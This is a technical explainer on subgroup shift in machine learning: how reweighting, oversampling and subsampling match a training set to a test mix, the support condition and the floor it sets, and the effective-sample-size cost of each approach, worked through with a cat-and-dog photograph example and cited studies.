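# Subsampling Training Data to Match Test Subgroups: Support, Sample Size and Variance

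## What is subgroup shift, and how could a different training subset help?

Subgroup shift is a change in the proportions of a population's subgroups between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. Much of the literature calls it subpopulation shift. A subgroup, or subtype, is any part of the population on which a model may behave differently than it does on the rest, such as night-time photographs, the patients of one hospital, or one species within a genus. A subgroup can lie inside a single class or cut across several.

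Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and its training set holds 900 indoor photographs and 100 outdoor ones. After training, it correctly labels 95% of new indoor photographs and 65% of new outdoor ones. If new photographs arrive in the same mix, its average accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65% = 92%. If it is then used with garden cameras, where 90% of the photographs are outdoor ones, its average accuracy falls to 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 65% = 68%. Its accuracy on each kind of photograph hasn't changed, but the average falls because more of the photographs are outdoor ones, which it labels less accurately.

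In general, for a fixed model and two subgroups, the change in average loss equals the change in one subgroup's share times the gap between the two subgroups' losses (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*). Here the change is 0.8 × 30 = 24 points. Even a large shift therefore doesn't change the average loss of a model that performs equally well on both subgroups, and a shift towards the easier subgroup lowers it.

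Researchers also commonly use the 90/10 reversal to build experiments. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) trained classifiers on 500 celebrity portraits from the CelebA data set. In training, 90% of the portraits had some trait, such as heavy makeup, while in testing 90% lacked it. They did the same with 5,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 collection, using 90% clean and 10% corrupted images (blurred, for instance) in training and swapping the shares at test time.

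Because an average can hide a weak subgroup, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. In the toy example, it is 65% before and after the shift. Kim and colleagues simulated four groups, two of which together made up 90% of the training data. They tested TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, on equal shares of all four. Its accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was only about 31% in the worst group.

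### How the training mix shapes the model

The arithmetic so far holds the classifier fixed. Changing the training data changes the classifier, and the proposed remedy depends on that.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model f with the lowest average loss on the data as collected:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. Every example has equal weight, so nine tenths of the terms in the toy objective come from indoor photographs. A model trained with ERM will therefore usually learn a rule that improves predictions indoors, even if it worsens them outdoors.

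In the CelebA training set, for example, about 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men, according to the group counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). A classifier trained to recognise blond hair can therefore lower its average loss by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair. The errors this causes add little to the average loss, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits show blond men. Suppose we keep only 1,387 portraits from each of the four combinations of sex and hair colour. In the remaining 5,548 portraits, sex does not predict hair colour, so the classifier can no longer lower its average loss by using this shortcut.

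Kim and colleagues prove a limited version of this idea for two subgroups and a misleading feature that always agrees with the label in the first subgroup and always contradicts it in the second. As the first subgroup's share of the training data rises above one half, the second subgroup's excess loss under ERM never shrinks. It can stay constant, because a model that can do without the misleading feature may perform equally well on both subgroups at every mix.

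A different subset is better only for a particular use. If retraining on mostly outdoor photographs gave 85% accuracy on both indoor and outdoor photographs, accuracy on the garden cameras would rise by 17 points, but accuracy on the original, mostly indoor mix would fall by 7 points.

### Describing the mix

Choosing a subset deliberately requires describing the two mixes in the same terms, which can be done with bins. A bin is one cell of a partition of the inputs, such as a labelled group, a cluster of similar inputs, or a cell of a histogram. Bins are an attempt to capture the subgroups that exist in the population, and they may not match those subgroups exactly. In the toy example they do match, with one bin for indoor photographs and one for outdoor.

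The share of examples in each bin is the binned distribution, written p for the training data and p* for the test data. In the order indoor, outdoor, the toy example has p = (0.9, 0.1) and p* = (0.1, 0.9). Two quantities compare them:

- The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the shares, bin by bin. It runs from 0, for identical mixes, to 2, for mixes with no bin in common. Here it is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.
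- The density ratio of a bin is its test share divided by its training share, w = p*/p. It is 1/9 for indoor photographs and 9 for outdoor ones. The largest ratio over all bins, written M, is therefore 9.

Ratios in benchmark data can be higher than that. Waterbirds, a set of bird images pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has 4,795 training images, 56 of them in its smallest group. If its four groups were equally common in the test data, the smallest group's density ratio would be about 21.

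Matching the shares of the bins reproduces the test population only under one assumption about what stays the same: within a bin, inputs and labels have the same distribution in training and at test time. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, write it as a pair of equations, with g for the group:

p_train(y, g, x) = p_train(g) · p(y, x | g)

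p_test(y, g, x) = p_test(g) · p(y, x | g)

Only the first factor on the right differs between the two lines. For the garden cameras, this means that their outdoor photographs must look like those in the training set and show cats and dogs in the same proportion. Snow on the lawn or a neighbourhood with more dogs could break this assumption. Defining bins by class as well as setting would allow for the extra dogs but not for the snow. Idrissi and colleagues define their groups in this way, as combinations of class and attribute.

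A lecture note by Hsu (2023), *Balanced error rate*, shows where reweighting relies on the assumption that each subgroup has the same distribution in the source and target populations. Hsu takes two subgroups, one much rarer than the other in the source data, and a target population in which each makes up half. He weights every error by one half divided by its subgroup's share of the source data. The weighted error rate then estimates the plain average of the two subgroups' error rates in the source, with or without the assumption. Hsu needs the assumption to conclude that this average is also the error rate in the target population, because the weights correct for the subgroups' shares but not for changes within a subgroup.

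### Reweighting, oversampling and subsampling

There are three usual ways to make the toy training set resemble the garden cameras' mix.

| Treatment | Indoor photographs | Outdoor photographs | Outdoor share of the total loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 900, once each | 100, once each | 10% |
| Reweighting | 900, weight 1/9 each | 100, weight 9 each | 90% |
| Oversampling | 900, once each | 100, 81 copies each | 90% |
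| Subsampling | 11, once each | 100, once each | 90% |

Reweighting, also called importance weighting, keeps every example and multiplies its loss by the density ratio of its bin. The 900 indoor photographs then count as much as 100 unweighted examples, and the 100 outdoor ones count as much as 900.

Oversampling repeats examples from bins that are too rare. Instead of storing 81 copies of each outdoor photograph, a training program can draw the examples for each step at random, with a higher probability for outdoor ones, so that batches have the wanted mix on average. Idrissi and colleagues call this variant reweighting too, which can be confusing because it changes how often an example is drawn, not how its loss is weighted.

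Subsampling keeps only some examples, chosen so that the kept set itself has the wanted binned distribution. The toy version keeps all 100 outdoor photographs and a random 11 of the indoor ones. The resulting mix is within 0.002 of the target in L1 distance, and the difference is due to rounding. This discards 889 of the 1,000 photographs, which looks wasteful next to a table row that keeps them all. All three treatments aim at the same weighted average loss, so any advantage of discarding data has to come from how training on a finite data set proceeds.

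### What is known about the test mix

The toy calculation needed the bin of every training photograph and the shares at test time. In practice one or both may be missing.

Matching has a precise meaning when the test mix is known, for example from a census or from counting a trial batch of photographs from the new cameras. We can then calculate the density ratios by dividing each subgroup's share of the test data by its share of the training data, and work out the composition of a matching subset.

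Often the training examples have group labels, but the mix of groups at test time is unknown. The usual aim is then to guard against every possible mix. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal as finding the model with the smallest loss under the least favourable mix. This is the same as finding the model with the smallest loss in its worst group, since the least favourable mix consists of that group alone. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains for this goal directly. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) describes it as minimising the worst-case training loss over predefined groups.

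A simpler approach is to give every group an equal share of the training data, either by subsampling each group to the size of the smallest or by sampling all groups equally often. Equal shares are a convention, though, and other mixes can work as well. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed the accuracy of the best linear classifier over a grid of training mixes, using a theoretical model with four groups and a balanced test set. The balanced training mix reached 92.1%, and the top tenth of all mixes reached at least 91.8%.

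Sometimes the group labels are missing too. *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (2023) calls the settings with and without group labels group-aware and group-oblivious, and notes that many real applications lack these labels for training data. *ProME* (2026) describes the task without labels as building training environments that can stand in for the unknown groups. Kim and colleagues cluster the training examples within each class and treat the clusters as groups. Just Train Twice trains a crude first model and gives extra weight to the examples it gets wrong, on the guess that these come from neglected subgroups.

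In this step, Slavutsky and Blei draw many small random subsets, called synthetic environments, without using groups. They rely on chance to make some of the subsets lopsided. With enough draws, at least one is likely to come close to the unknown test mix in L1 distance, provided that every bin in that mix has training examples. They can't tell which subset that is, so they train for good performance across all of them.

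Idrissi and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose the settings for every method in their comparison, including those that train without such labels. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by between 10 and 24 points, depending on the method. Some published results for the group-oblivious setting therefore still depend on a modest number of group labels.

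### Missing subgroups and fewer useful examples

None of the treatments in the table can supply examples of a subgroup that is missing from the training set. If the garden cameras also record foxes' dens at night, and the training set has no night-time photographs, no subset of it will have any either, and the density ratio for that bin will have a denominator of zero. Yang and colleagues list this case, which they call attribute generalisation, among their basic types of subgroup shift. Holstege and colleagues exclude it from the scope of their weighting method.

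Test subgroups that are missing from the training data are not rare. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) give the example of a classifier for biodiversity monitoring, which keeps meeting newly catalogued species of a known genus. They trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories, left some subtypes of each category out of training, and compared accuracy on the included and omitted subtypes. On most of their benchmarks, accuracy was 29 to 40 points lower on the omitted subtypes. On iNaturalist, where training covered 3,427 species in 25 biological orders, the loss was only 7 to 13 points, so a missing subtype may do limited harm when the training data sample its category densely. The classifiers' confidence fell much less than their accuracy, by 2 to 16 points, which makes the failure hard to notice from their output.

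Even when every bin has examples, matching leaves fewer useful ones. Subsampling keeps only 111 of the 1,000 photographs. Reweighting keeps all 1,000 but has a similar problem. Holstege and colleagues note that density-ratio weights lead to the right model as the sample grows without limit, but that in a limited sample they tend to put too much weight on a few minority examples, so the fitted model varies strongly with which examples happen to be in the sample. Suppose 10 of the 100 outdoor photographs have the wrong label. They carry 1% of the total weight in the original data, and 9% after either reweighting or subsampling.

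## Which test subgroups can no subset of the training data cover?

A subset can match the test mix only if every bin that occurs at test time also contains training examples. In symbols, this support condition is

p*_b > 0 ⟹ p_b > 0, for every bin b

where p_b is the share of bin b in the training set at hand. Reweighting, oversampling and subsampling all depend on it, because each of them amounts to giving every training example i a weight vᵢ ≥ 0. Subsampling uses the weights 0 and 1, oversampling uses whole numbers, and reweighting uses density ratios. The share of bin b then becomes

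q_b = (sum of vᵢ over the examples in bin b) / (sum of vᵢ over all examples)

For an empty bin the numerator has no terms, so q_b is zero whatever the weights are.

A bin may have no training examples because nobody collected data there, or by chance. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) constructs a case where samples of equal size are drawn from the training and test distributions and, with a probability of at least 23%, a small region of inputs contains test points but no training points. A bin with only a handful of training examples satisfies the condition, but matching can then mean discarding much of the training data, as the next section explains.

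For inputs that vary continuously, Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define the support of a distribution as the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. They also show that the training distribution doesn't determine the labels of inputs outside its support. Any average difference between training and test labels over those inputs is therefore arbitrary, and no amount of training data can estimate it. Matching relies on the assumption that a bin's contents stay the same, and nobody can therefore check that assumption in an empty bin.

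### The smallest possible mismatch

The missing mass, written δ, is the share of the test distribution that lies in bins with no training examples. It sets a floor on how closely any subset or reweighting can match the test mix. Let q be any distribution over the occupied bins. Its L1 distance from p* is

Σ |q_b − p*_b| = Σ_empty p*_b + Σ_occupied |q_b − p*_b| ≥ δ + |Σ_occupied (q_b − p*_b)| = δ + (1 − (1 − δ)) = 2δ

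The empty bins contribute δ to the distance because q is zero there. The occupied bins contribute at least another δ, because their shares add up to 1 in q but only 1 − δ in the test set. The distance equals 2δ if and only if q gives every occupied bin at least its test share. Dropping the empty bins and dividing the remaining test shares by 1 − δ raises every one of them, so this renormalised mix achieves the minimum distance of 2δ.

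Suppose the garden cameras take 20% of their photographs at night, and the training set has no night-time photographs. Then δ = 0.2 and the floor is 0.4.

| Mix | Indoor | Outdoor, day | Outdoor, night | L1 distance from the cameras' mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden cameras | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0 |
| Training data as collected | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Renormalised test mix | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0% | 0.4 |
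| Night share moved to outdoor, day | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.4 |

To build the renormalised mix by subsampling, we would keep all 100 outdoor photographs and 14 of the 900 indoor ones. The mix in the last row has the same L1 distance, so that measure can't help us choose between the two. Renormalising keeps the 1:7 ratio of indoor to daytime outdoor photographs. Moving the whole night share to daytime outdoor photographs might work better if gardens at night look more like gardens by day than like living rooms, but we can only guess whether they do, because we have no photographs of gardens at night.

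The floor applies to the mix, and its effect on accuracy depends on how the model does in the empty bins. If the retrained classifier correctly labels 85% of both indoor and outdoor daytime photographs, its accuracy on the garden cameras is 0.8 × 85% = 68%, plus a fifth of its accuracy at night. The total can be anywhere from 68% to 88%, and the training data alone can't narrow that range. Drawing the subset at random doesn't avoid the floor either.

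### What weighting leaves out

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four relations between the training and test supports. It defines support over input-label pairs, so a familiar input with a label it never had in training also falls outside the training support.

| Relation | Example | Importance-weighted training loss |
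|---|---|---|
| The supports coincide | Indoor and outdoor photographs in both | Equals the test loss |
| Training support is wider | The cameras record only outdoors, by day | Equals the test loss |
| Test support is wider | The cameras also record at night | Is lower than the test loss |
| The supports partly overlap | The cameras record outdoors, day and night, but never indoors | Is lower than the test loss |

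These statements are about expected losses with the correct weights, and they hold for every classifier as long as the loss is always positive, as cross-entropy is. In the last two rows, the weighted loss omits exactly the part of the test loss that comes from the uncovered region. Minimising the weighted loss can still produce a good classifier if the pattern in the covered region happens to continue into the uncovered one.

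Fang and colleagues illustrate the role of luck with points in four squares, arranged two by two. The training data come only from the two squares on the left, where the upper square is red and the lower one blue. If each square on the right has the same colour as the one to its left, a classifier with weighted training extends the boundary to the right and does very well. If the colours on the right are swapped, the same boundary misclassifies every point there, and accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing. The 200 training points come from the left squares in both versions, so they cannot be used to tell which version applies.

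Their remedy, generalised importance weighting, adds the omitted part back. In the notation used here, its objective is

(1 − δ) · (weighted training loss, matched to the covered part of the test distribution) + δ · (average loss on test examples from the uncovered part)

This needs a validation set of labelled examples from the test distribution. The procedure first trains a network briefly on the training data and uses it to turn each image into a list of features. A one-class support vector machine then learns a boundary around the training features. The procedure estimates the weights from the validation examples inside this boundary and adds those outside it to the training set. The fraction of validation examples outside the boundary is the estimate of δ.

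In one experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using only the digits 0 to 3, and tested it on all ten. They used two validation images per digit. With a perfect split, the 12 images of missing digits have 60% of the weight in the objective, because δ is 0.6. In another experiment, the training data covered two of the five classes in each of 20 broad image categories, and there were ten validation images for each of the 100 classes. Their method generally beat both ordinary importance weighting and training on the validation images alone. On the digits, it also improved when they used 20 validation images instead of 10.

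So the labelled test examples fill the empty bins, and the weighting handles only the rest. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the validation data must come from exactly the test distribution, that a very small set is not enough, and that using the same images for training and validation can make the results on the uncovered part look too good. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method that works with unlabelled data but still uses a small sample from the test distribution, for instance two sets of 50 images.

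### Unfamiliar inputs or changed labels?

A model may do badly on new data because the inputs are unfamiliar or because the labels that go with familiar inputs have changed. Reweighting can't fix the second problem, and it fixes the first only where training examples exist. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates the two problems by comparing labels only on inputs that are common in both the training data and the new data.

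Write P for the training distribution and Q for the test distribution. For a fixed model, R_P(x) is its expected loss at input x under the training labels, and R_Q(x) is the same under the test labels. Cai and colleagues introduce a third distribution of inputs, S, whose density is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). This is large where both populations have many examples and zero where either has none. The increase in loss then splits into three parts:

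E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first part measures how much harder the shared inputs are than typical training inputs. The middle part measures changed labels, since it holds the inputs fixed. The last part measures how much harder the test inputs are than the shared ones, and it is large when the model fails on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

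Suppose the original classifier, which mislabels 5% of indoor and 35% of daytime outdoor photographs, mislabels half of those taken at night. Its error is then 8% on the training mix and 35% on the garden cameras' mix. On the shared mix, which is about 51% indoor and 49% daytime outdoor, its error is 19.8%. Of the 27-point increase, 11.8 points therefore arise between the training mix and the shared mix, none from changed labels, and 15.2 between the shared mix and the cameras' mix. Moving from the shared mix to the cameras' daytime photographs accounts for about 11.5 of those 15.2 points, and adding the night-time photographs accounts for fewer than 4. The decomposition doesn't distinguish rare inputs from absent ones, so we still have to count the examples in each bin.

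Cai and colleagues estimate the shared distribution by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and giving most weight to the inputs it finds hard to place. They need some labelled test data, but only enough to evaluate a model. They tried the method on census records, predicting whether a person has a job:

- They trained one model only on people aged 25 or under. It reached 66% accuracy on the general population, and most of the loss came from inputs that were rare or absent in training. Refitting on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%.
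- They trained another on data that merely contained too many young people. It reached 69%, and the shared inputs accounted for more of the loss than before. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy to 80%.
- They trained a third on West Virginia, without information on education, and applied it to Maryland. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, with a substantial part due to changed labels. Adding education as an input brought accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

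No reweighting could have repaired the model trained on the young, because its training data contained nobody over 25.

### Experiments with absent subtypes

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) built an early large benchmark for this situation from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. It grouped the classes into broad categories and randomly divided each category's classes between training and testing. In one task, the model learns the label "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese, then has to apply it to Great Pyrenees and papillons.

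The table gives their results for ResNet-50, a standard image network. The number in each task's name is its number of categories.

| Task | Subtypes per category in training | Accuracy on training subtypes | Accuracy on absent subtypes | The same, after retraining the last layer on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 4 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 2 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
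| Non-living-26 | 2 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

If each subtype is a bin, the training and test data share no bins, so the missing mass is 1 and the L1 distance is 2, its maximum. Accuracy on the subtypes absent from training is still far above the 3% to 8% that guessing would give.

To check that the absent subtypes weren't ambiguous, Santurkar and colleagues showed people example images from two unnamed categories and asked them to sort new images between the two. People's accuracy fell only slightly on absent subtypes. The best network was more accurate than people on the training subtypes but less accurate on the absent ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people could still use what they already knew about animals, but it does show that the images contain enough information. Common ways of making networks more robust, such as training on images with random patches erased, raised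 the fraction of accuracy retained on absent subtypes by a few percentage points at most.

Su and colleagues found that their networks stayed confident on subtypes absent from the training data, even as accuracy fell. They also measured the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Their largest test used 25 broad categories, with 383 subtypes in the training data and 3,872 absent from it. For ResNet-50, the calibration error was 2.5 points on the training subtypes and 21.7 points on the absent ones.

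To test whether any equally damaging change would have the same effect, they blurred or otherwise corrupted images of familiar subtypes until accuracy fell as much as it had on new subtypes. Across four benchmarks, corruption lowered the network's confidence by 17.3 points on average, while new subtypes lowered it by only 9.9.

The drop in accuracy on absent subtypes varied widely between categories. The training data contained 117 subtypes of dog, and accuracy was 98.7% on familiar dogs and 96.0% on absent ones. For big cats, with three subtypes in training, accuracy fell from 96.0% on familiar subtypes to 5.3% on absent ones. The number of subtypes may not fully explain the difference, since "cat" was another of the 25 categories and is easy to confuse with big cats. But Su and colleagues also varied the number of subtypes directly, with the number of images per category fixed. Going from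 one training subtype to four raised accuracy on absent subtypes from 26.1% to 45.8% and reduced the rise in calibration error from 30.6 to 22.6 points.

### Support in a learned representation

Papillons fall in a bin with no training images only if each bin is a breed. A neural network converts each image into features and bases its answer on them, and a papillon's features may lie among those of other dogs. The support condition can then hold for the features even though it fails for the inputs. This would explain why accuracy drops less when the missing subtypes are closely related to the training ones, as Santurkar and colleagues found when they replaced their random splits with deliberately easy and hard ones.

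*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that a model can transfer from one population to another if their supports overlap, even if their densities differ. But it adds a condition on the representation, because one that discards information can create overlap by merging inputs that need different answers. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same features has perfect overlap but is useless.

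Real networks show a milder form of this. Su and colleagues measured how far each image's features lay from the centre of the nearest category. By this measure, the absent subtypes looked slightly less novel than the training subtypes, yet accuracy on them was about 30 points lower on the largest benchmark. With a network pretrained on a thousand ImageNet classes, the absent subtypes became fairly easy to distinguish by the same measure, but the accuracy gap only narrowed from 30.3 to 28.0 points. So overlap in feature space doesn't by itself predict whether the answers will be right.

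Forcing the features to overlap can increase another part of the loss. Cai and colleagues examined DANN, a method that trains a network to produce features that don't reveal whether an image came from the training or the test population. On satellite photographs, DANN reduced the loss due to unfamiliar features, but the loss due to changed labels for a given set of features grew. Overall accuracy on the test data was no better than with ordinary training.

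When bins come from clustering a network's features, the training data may therefore lack some subtypes even if no bin is empty. Wide bins can hide missing subtypes in the same way, as described in a later section.

### What to do about an empty bin

If the training data has no examples of a subgroup, only collecting new data can cover it. The last column of the BREEDS table shows the gain from retraining only a network's final layer on the missing subtypes, though that retraining used a full training set of them. If new subtypes will keep appearing in the test population, they can't all be collected in advance. In that case, the results on one to four subtypes favour collecting a few images of many subtypes over many images of one.

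When collection is too slow or expensive, we can restrict the claim to the covered bins. For the garden cameras, this means claiming 85% accuracy by day and making no claim about night. This works well for the cameras because we can use the time of day to identify night-time photographs and send them to a person. New subtypes rarely have such a marker. Su and colleagues tried to detect them by flagging images on which the model had low confidence, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images. This caught only 12% to 16% of the images of absent subtypes on three ImageNet-based benchmarks, and 6% on iNaturalist.

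Reporting higher uncertainty takes even less effort, but the usual methods set the uncertainty from familiar data. Temperature scaling, for example, softens all of a network's confidence scores by one factor, chosen on held-out images. When Su and colleagues chose the factor on the training subtypes, the calibration error on absent subtypes fell only from 21.7 to 17.8 points on their largest benchmark. Choosing the factor on the absent subtypes reduced the error to between 2 and 5 points across benchmarks, but it made the network underconfident on familiar images and required labelled examples of the absent subtypes.

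Conformal prediction has a similar limit. It outputs a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* gives an example in which a region keeps a fixed share of the test distribution while calibration data there become vanishingly rare, and the sets contain the right label less often than the chosen rate. Weighting the calibration data towards the test mix still requires those data to cover the test support, and *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), which uses such weights to detect anomalies, assumes that they cover it sufficiently.

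## How is a matching subset built when the test mix is known, and what does it cost?

Suppose a new training set for the cameras includes the missing night-time photographs. The cameras will now cover both the house and the garden, and we know the mix of photographs they take.

| Bin | Training examples | Training share p | Test share p* | Density ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 9,000 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
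| Outdoor, day | 800 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 3.75 |
| Outdoor, night | 200 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 15 |

Every bin has training examples, so a matching subset exists. The training set has n = 10,000 photographs, and the largest density ratio is M = 15.

### Three ways to draw the subset

The simplest method is to draw a fixed quota from each bin. We choose the subset's size m, multiply it by each test share, and draw that many examples at random from each bin, without replacement. For m = 500, the quotas are 200 indoor, 150 daytime and 150 night-time photographs. The subset matches the test mix exactly, apart from rounding, but we have to sort all the data into bins before drawing anything.

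Rejection sampling decides on one example at a time. We look up the density ratio w of the example's bin, generate a random number between 0 and 1, and keep the example if the number is below w/M. Here we keep every night-time photograph, a quarter of the daytime ones and about 3% of the indoor ones. The probability that a random training example comes from bin b and that we keep it is

p_b · (w_b / M) = p*_b / M

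Summing this over the bins gives 1/M, the probability of keeping an example. Dividing each bin's term by 1/M leaves p*_b, so the kept examples follow the test mix. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, credit the method to John von Neumann and prove the same result for continuous inputs, where each input has its own density ratio and we don't need bins.

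On average we keep 267 indoor, 200 daytime and 200 night-time photographs. The first two numbers vary by chance, so the subset's mix typically differs from the test mix by an L1 distance of about 0.03. We also need to know M. If we use 30 instead of 15, we keep half as many photographs. If we use 10, the subset has too few night-time photographs, because we would need to keep each one one and a half times.

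Importance resampling avoids this limit by drawing examples with replacement, each with probability proportional to its density ratio. After 10,000 draws, we expect 4,000 indoor, 3,000 daytime and 3,000 night-time photographs. But the night-time draws are copies of the same 200 photographs, about 15 of each, and about 5,800 of the 9,000 indoor photographs are never drawn.

Copying photographs gives the right mix to a training program that can't weight its losses. The copies add no new night-time scenes, so if none of the 200 photographs shows a white cat, none of the 3,000 does either. Copies of one photograph may also end up in both the training and validation data, which can make validation unreliable, so we have to split the data before resampling.

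If we draw without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the density ratios, we don't get the test mix, because each photograph we remove from a small bin makes us less likely to draw from that bin again. Drawing 667 this way gives about 317 indoor, 209 daytime and 141 night-time photographs, an L1 error of about 0.18.

### The largest exact match

A subset of m examples with exactly the test mix needs m · p*_b examples from bin b, and the training set has only n · p_b. Without copies, we therefore need

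m · p*_b ≤ n · p_b, or equivalently m ≤ n / w_b, for every bin b

The bin with the largest density ratio limits the largest exact match to n/M examples, apart from rounding. In the example, there are enough indoor photographs for a subset of 22,500 and enough daytime ones for 2,667, but only enough night-time ones for 667. The largest matching subset therefore contains all 200 night-time photographs, 200 of the 800 daytime ones and 267 of the 9,000 indoor ones.

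When the test mix has equal shares of every group, the subset's size under this rule is the number of groups times the size of the smallest group. The balanced CelebA subset therefore had 5,548 portraits, because the smallest of its four groups, blond men, had 1,387.

More data enlarges an exactly matched subset only if it goes into the limiting bin. Another 9,000 indoor photographs would leave the subset at 667, while another 200 night-time ones would double it to 1,333.

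### What weighting is worth

Reweighting uses all 10,000 photographs, but they are less informative about the test mix than 10,000 photographs drawn from it. To find how many photographs from the test mix would be equally informative, we can take a fixed classifier and work out how precisely the training data let us estimate its average test loss.

Assume that the loss has the same variance σ² within every bin. The weighted average loss is the sum over bins of p*_b times the average loss in bin b. If we treat the bin counts as fixed, its variance is

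Σ p*_b² · σ² / (n · p_b) = (σ² / n) · Σ p_b · w_b²

An unweighted set of N examples with exactly the test mix would give a variance of σ²/N. The two are equal when N is the effective sample size

n_eff = n / (Σ p_b · w_b²)

The denominator is the average of w² over the training data. Here it is 0.18 + 1.125 + 4.5 ≈ 5.80, so weighting gives an effective sample size of about 1,723, more than 2.5 times the size of the exact subset.

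Weighting never comes out below the exact subset by this measure. Since p_b · w_b = p*_b,

Σ p_b · w_b² = Σ p*_b · w_b ≤ M · Σ p*_b = M

and therefore n_eff ≥ n/M. The two are equal only if every bin that occurs at test time has the ratio M. This happens, for instance, when the test mix lacks some of the training bins but has the rest in their original proportions. Subsampling then just removes the irrelevant examples, to which weighting would give no weight anyway.

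*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) traces the effective sample size to a 1992 report by Kong and says people have sometimes misused it since. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects it to the chi-squared divergence, a measure of mismatch equal to the training average of w², minus 1. According to *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021), the usual derivation of the formula rests on strong assumptions, and the result can differ substantially from the true ratio of variances. The survey also gives a more pessimistic formula, 1 divided by the largest weight after the weights are scaled to sum to 1. Here each scaled weight is w/n, so this formula gives n/M, the size of the exact subset.

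This comparison depends on the assumption of equal variance. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of indoor and daytime photographs and 30% of night-time ones. Its errors vary more on the night-time photographs, which have the largest weights. The standard error of its estimated error rate is 1.37 percentage points with the exact subset and 1.03 with weighting. An exact subset would need about 1,186 photographs to match the precision of weighting, compared with 1,723 under equal variance.

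The night-time photographs limit the precision of both methods. If we again assume equal variances, each bin's contribution to the variance of the estimate is p*_b² σ² divided by the number of photographs we use from that bin.

| Bin | Contribution to the variance, weighting | Contribution to the variance, exact subset |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 0.00002 σ² (3%) | 0.00060 σ² (40%) |
| Outdoor, day | 0.00011 σ² (19%) | 0.00045 σ² (30%) |
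| Outdoor, night | 0.00045 σ² (78%) | 0.00045 σ² (30%) |

The night-time contribution is the same in both columns because both methods use the same 200 night-time photographs. It is most of the variance under weighting but less than a third in the subset, where we have discarded so many indoor and daytime photographs that their contributions are just as large. Under weighting, even an unlimited supply of indoor and daytime photographs couldn't raise the effective sample size above 1/0.00045 ≈ 2,222. Doubling the number of indoor photographs would raise it only from 1,723 to 1,750, while doubling the night-time ones would raise it to 2,815.

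Resampling with replacement is slightly less precise than weighting, because the draws add randomness. If the bins have similar average losses, N draws add about σ²/N to the variance. The effective sample size falls from 1,723 to about 1,470 with 10,000 draws, or to about 1,694 with 100,000.

All these figures describe how precisely we can estimate the loss of a fixed classifier. Weighting the examples used to train a network may have quite different effects, as a later section explains.

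### Accepting a small mismatch

If 667 photographs are too few, we can keep more and accept an inexact mix. A subset of m examples can contain at most all n · p_b examples of bin b, so that bin's share is at most (n/m) · p_b. Any bin whose test share is higher than this falls short, and the other bins have to make up the difference. The smallest possible L1 error is therefore

2 · Σ max(0, p*_b − (n/m) · p_b)

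Block and Polyanskiy use the same sum, without the factor of 2, as a lower bound on the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. With 1,000 photographs, the night-time share is at most 200/1,000 = 0.2. This is 0.1 below the target, so the L1 error is 0.2. With 2,000 photographs, the L1 error is 0.4.

For the table, we keep all 200 night-time photographs and divide the remaining places between indoor and daytime ones in their test ratio of 4:3, until the daytime ones run out. The last column gives the effective sample size if we then weight the kept photographs to restore the exact test mix.

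| Subset size | Indoor | Outdoor, day | Outdoor, night | L1 error without weights | Effective sample size with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 667 | 267 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 667 |
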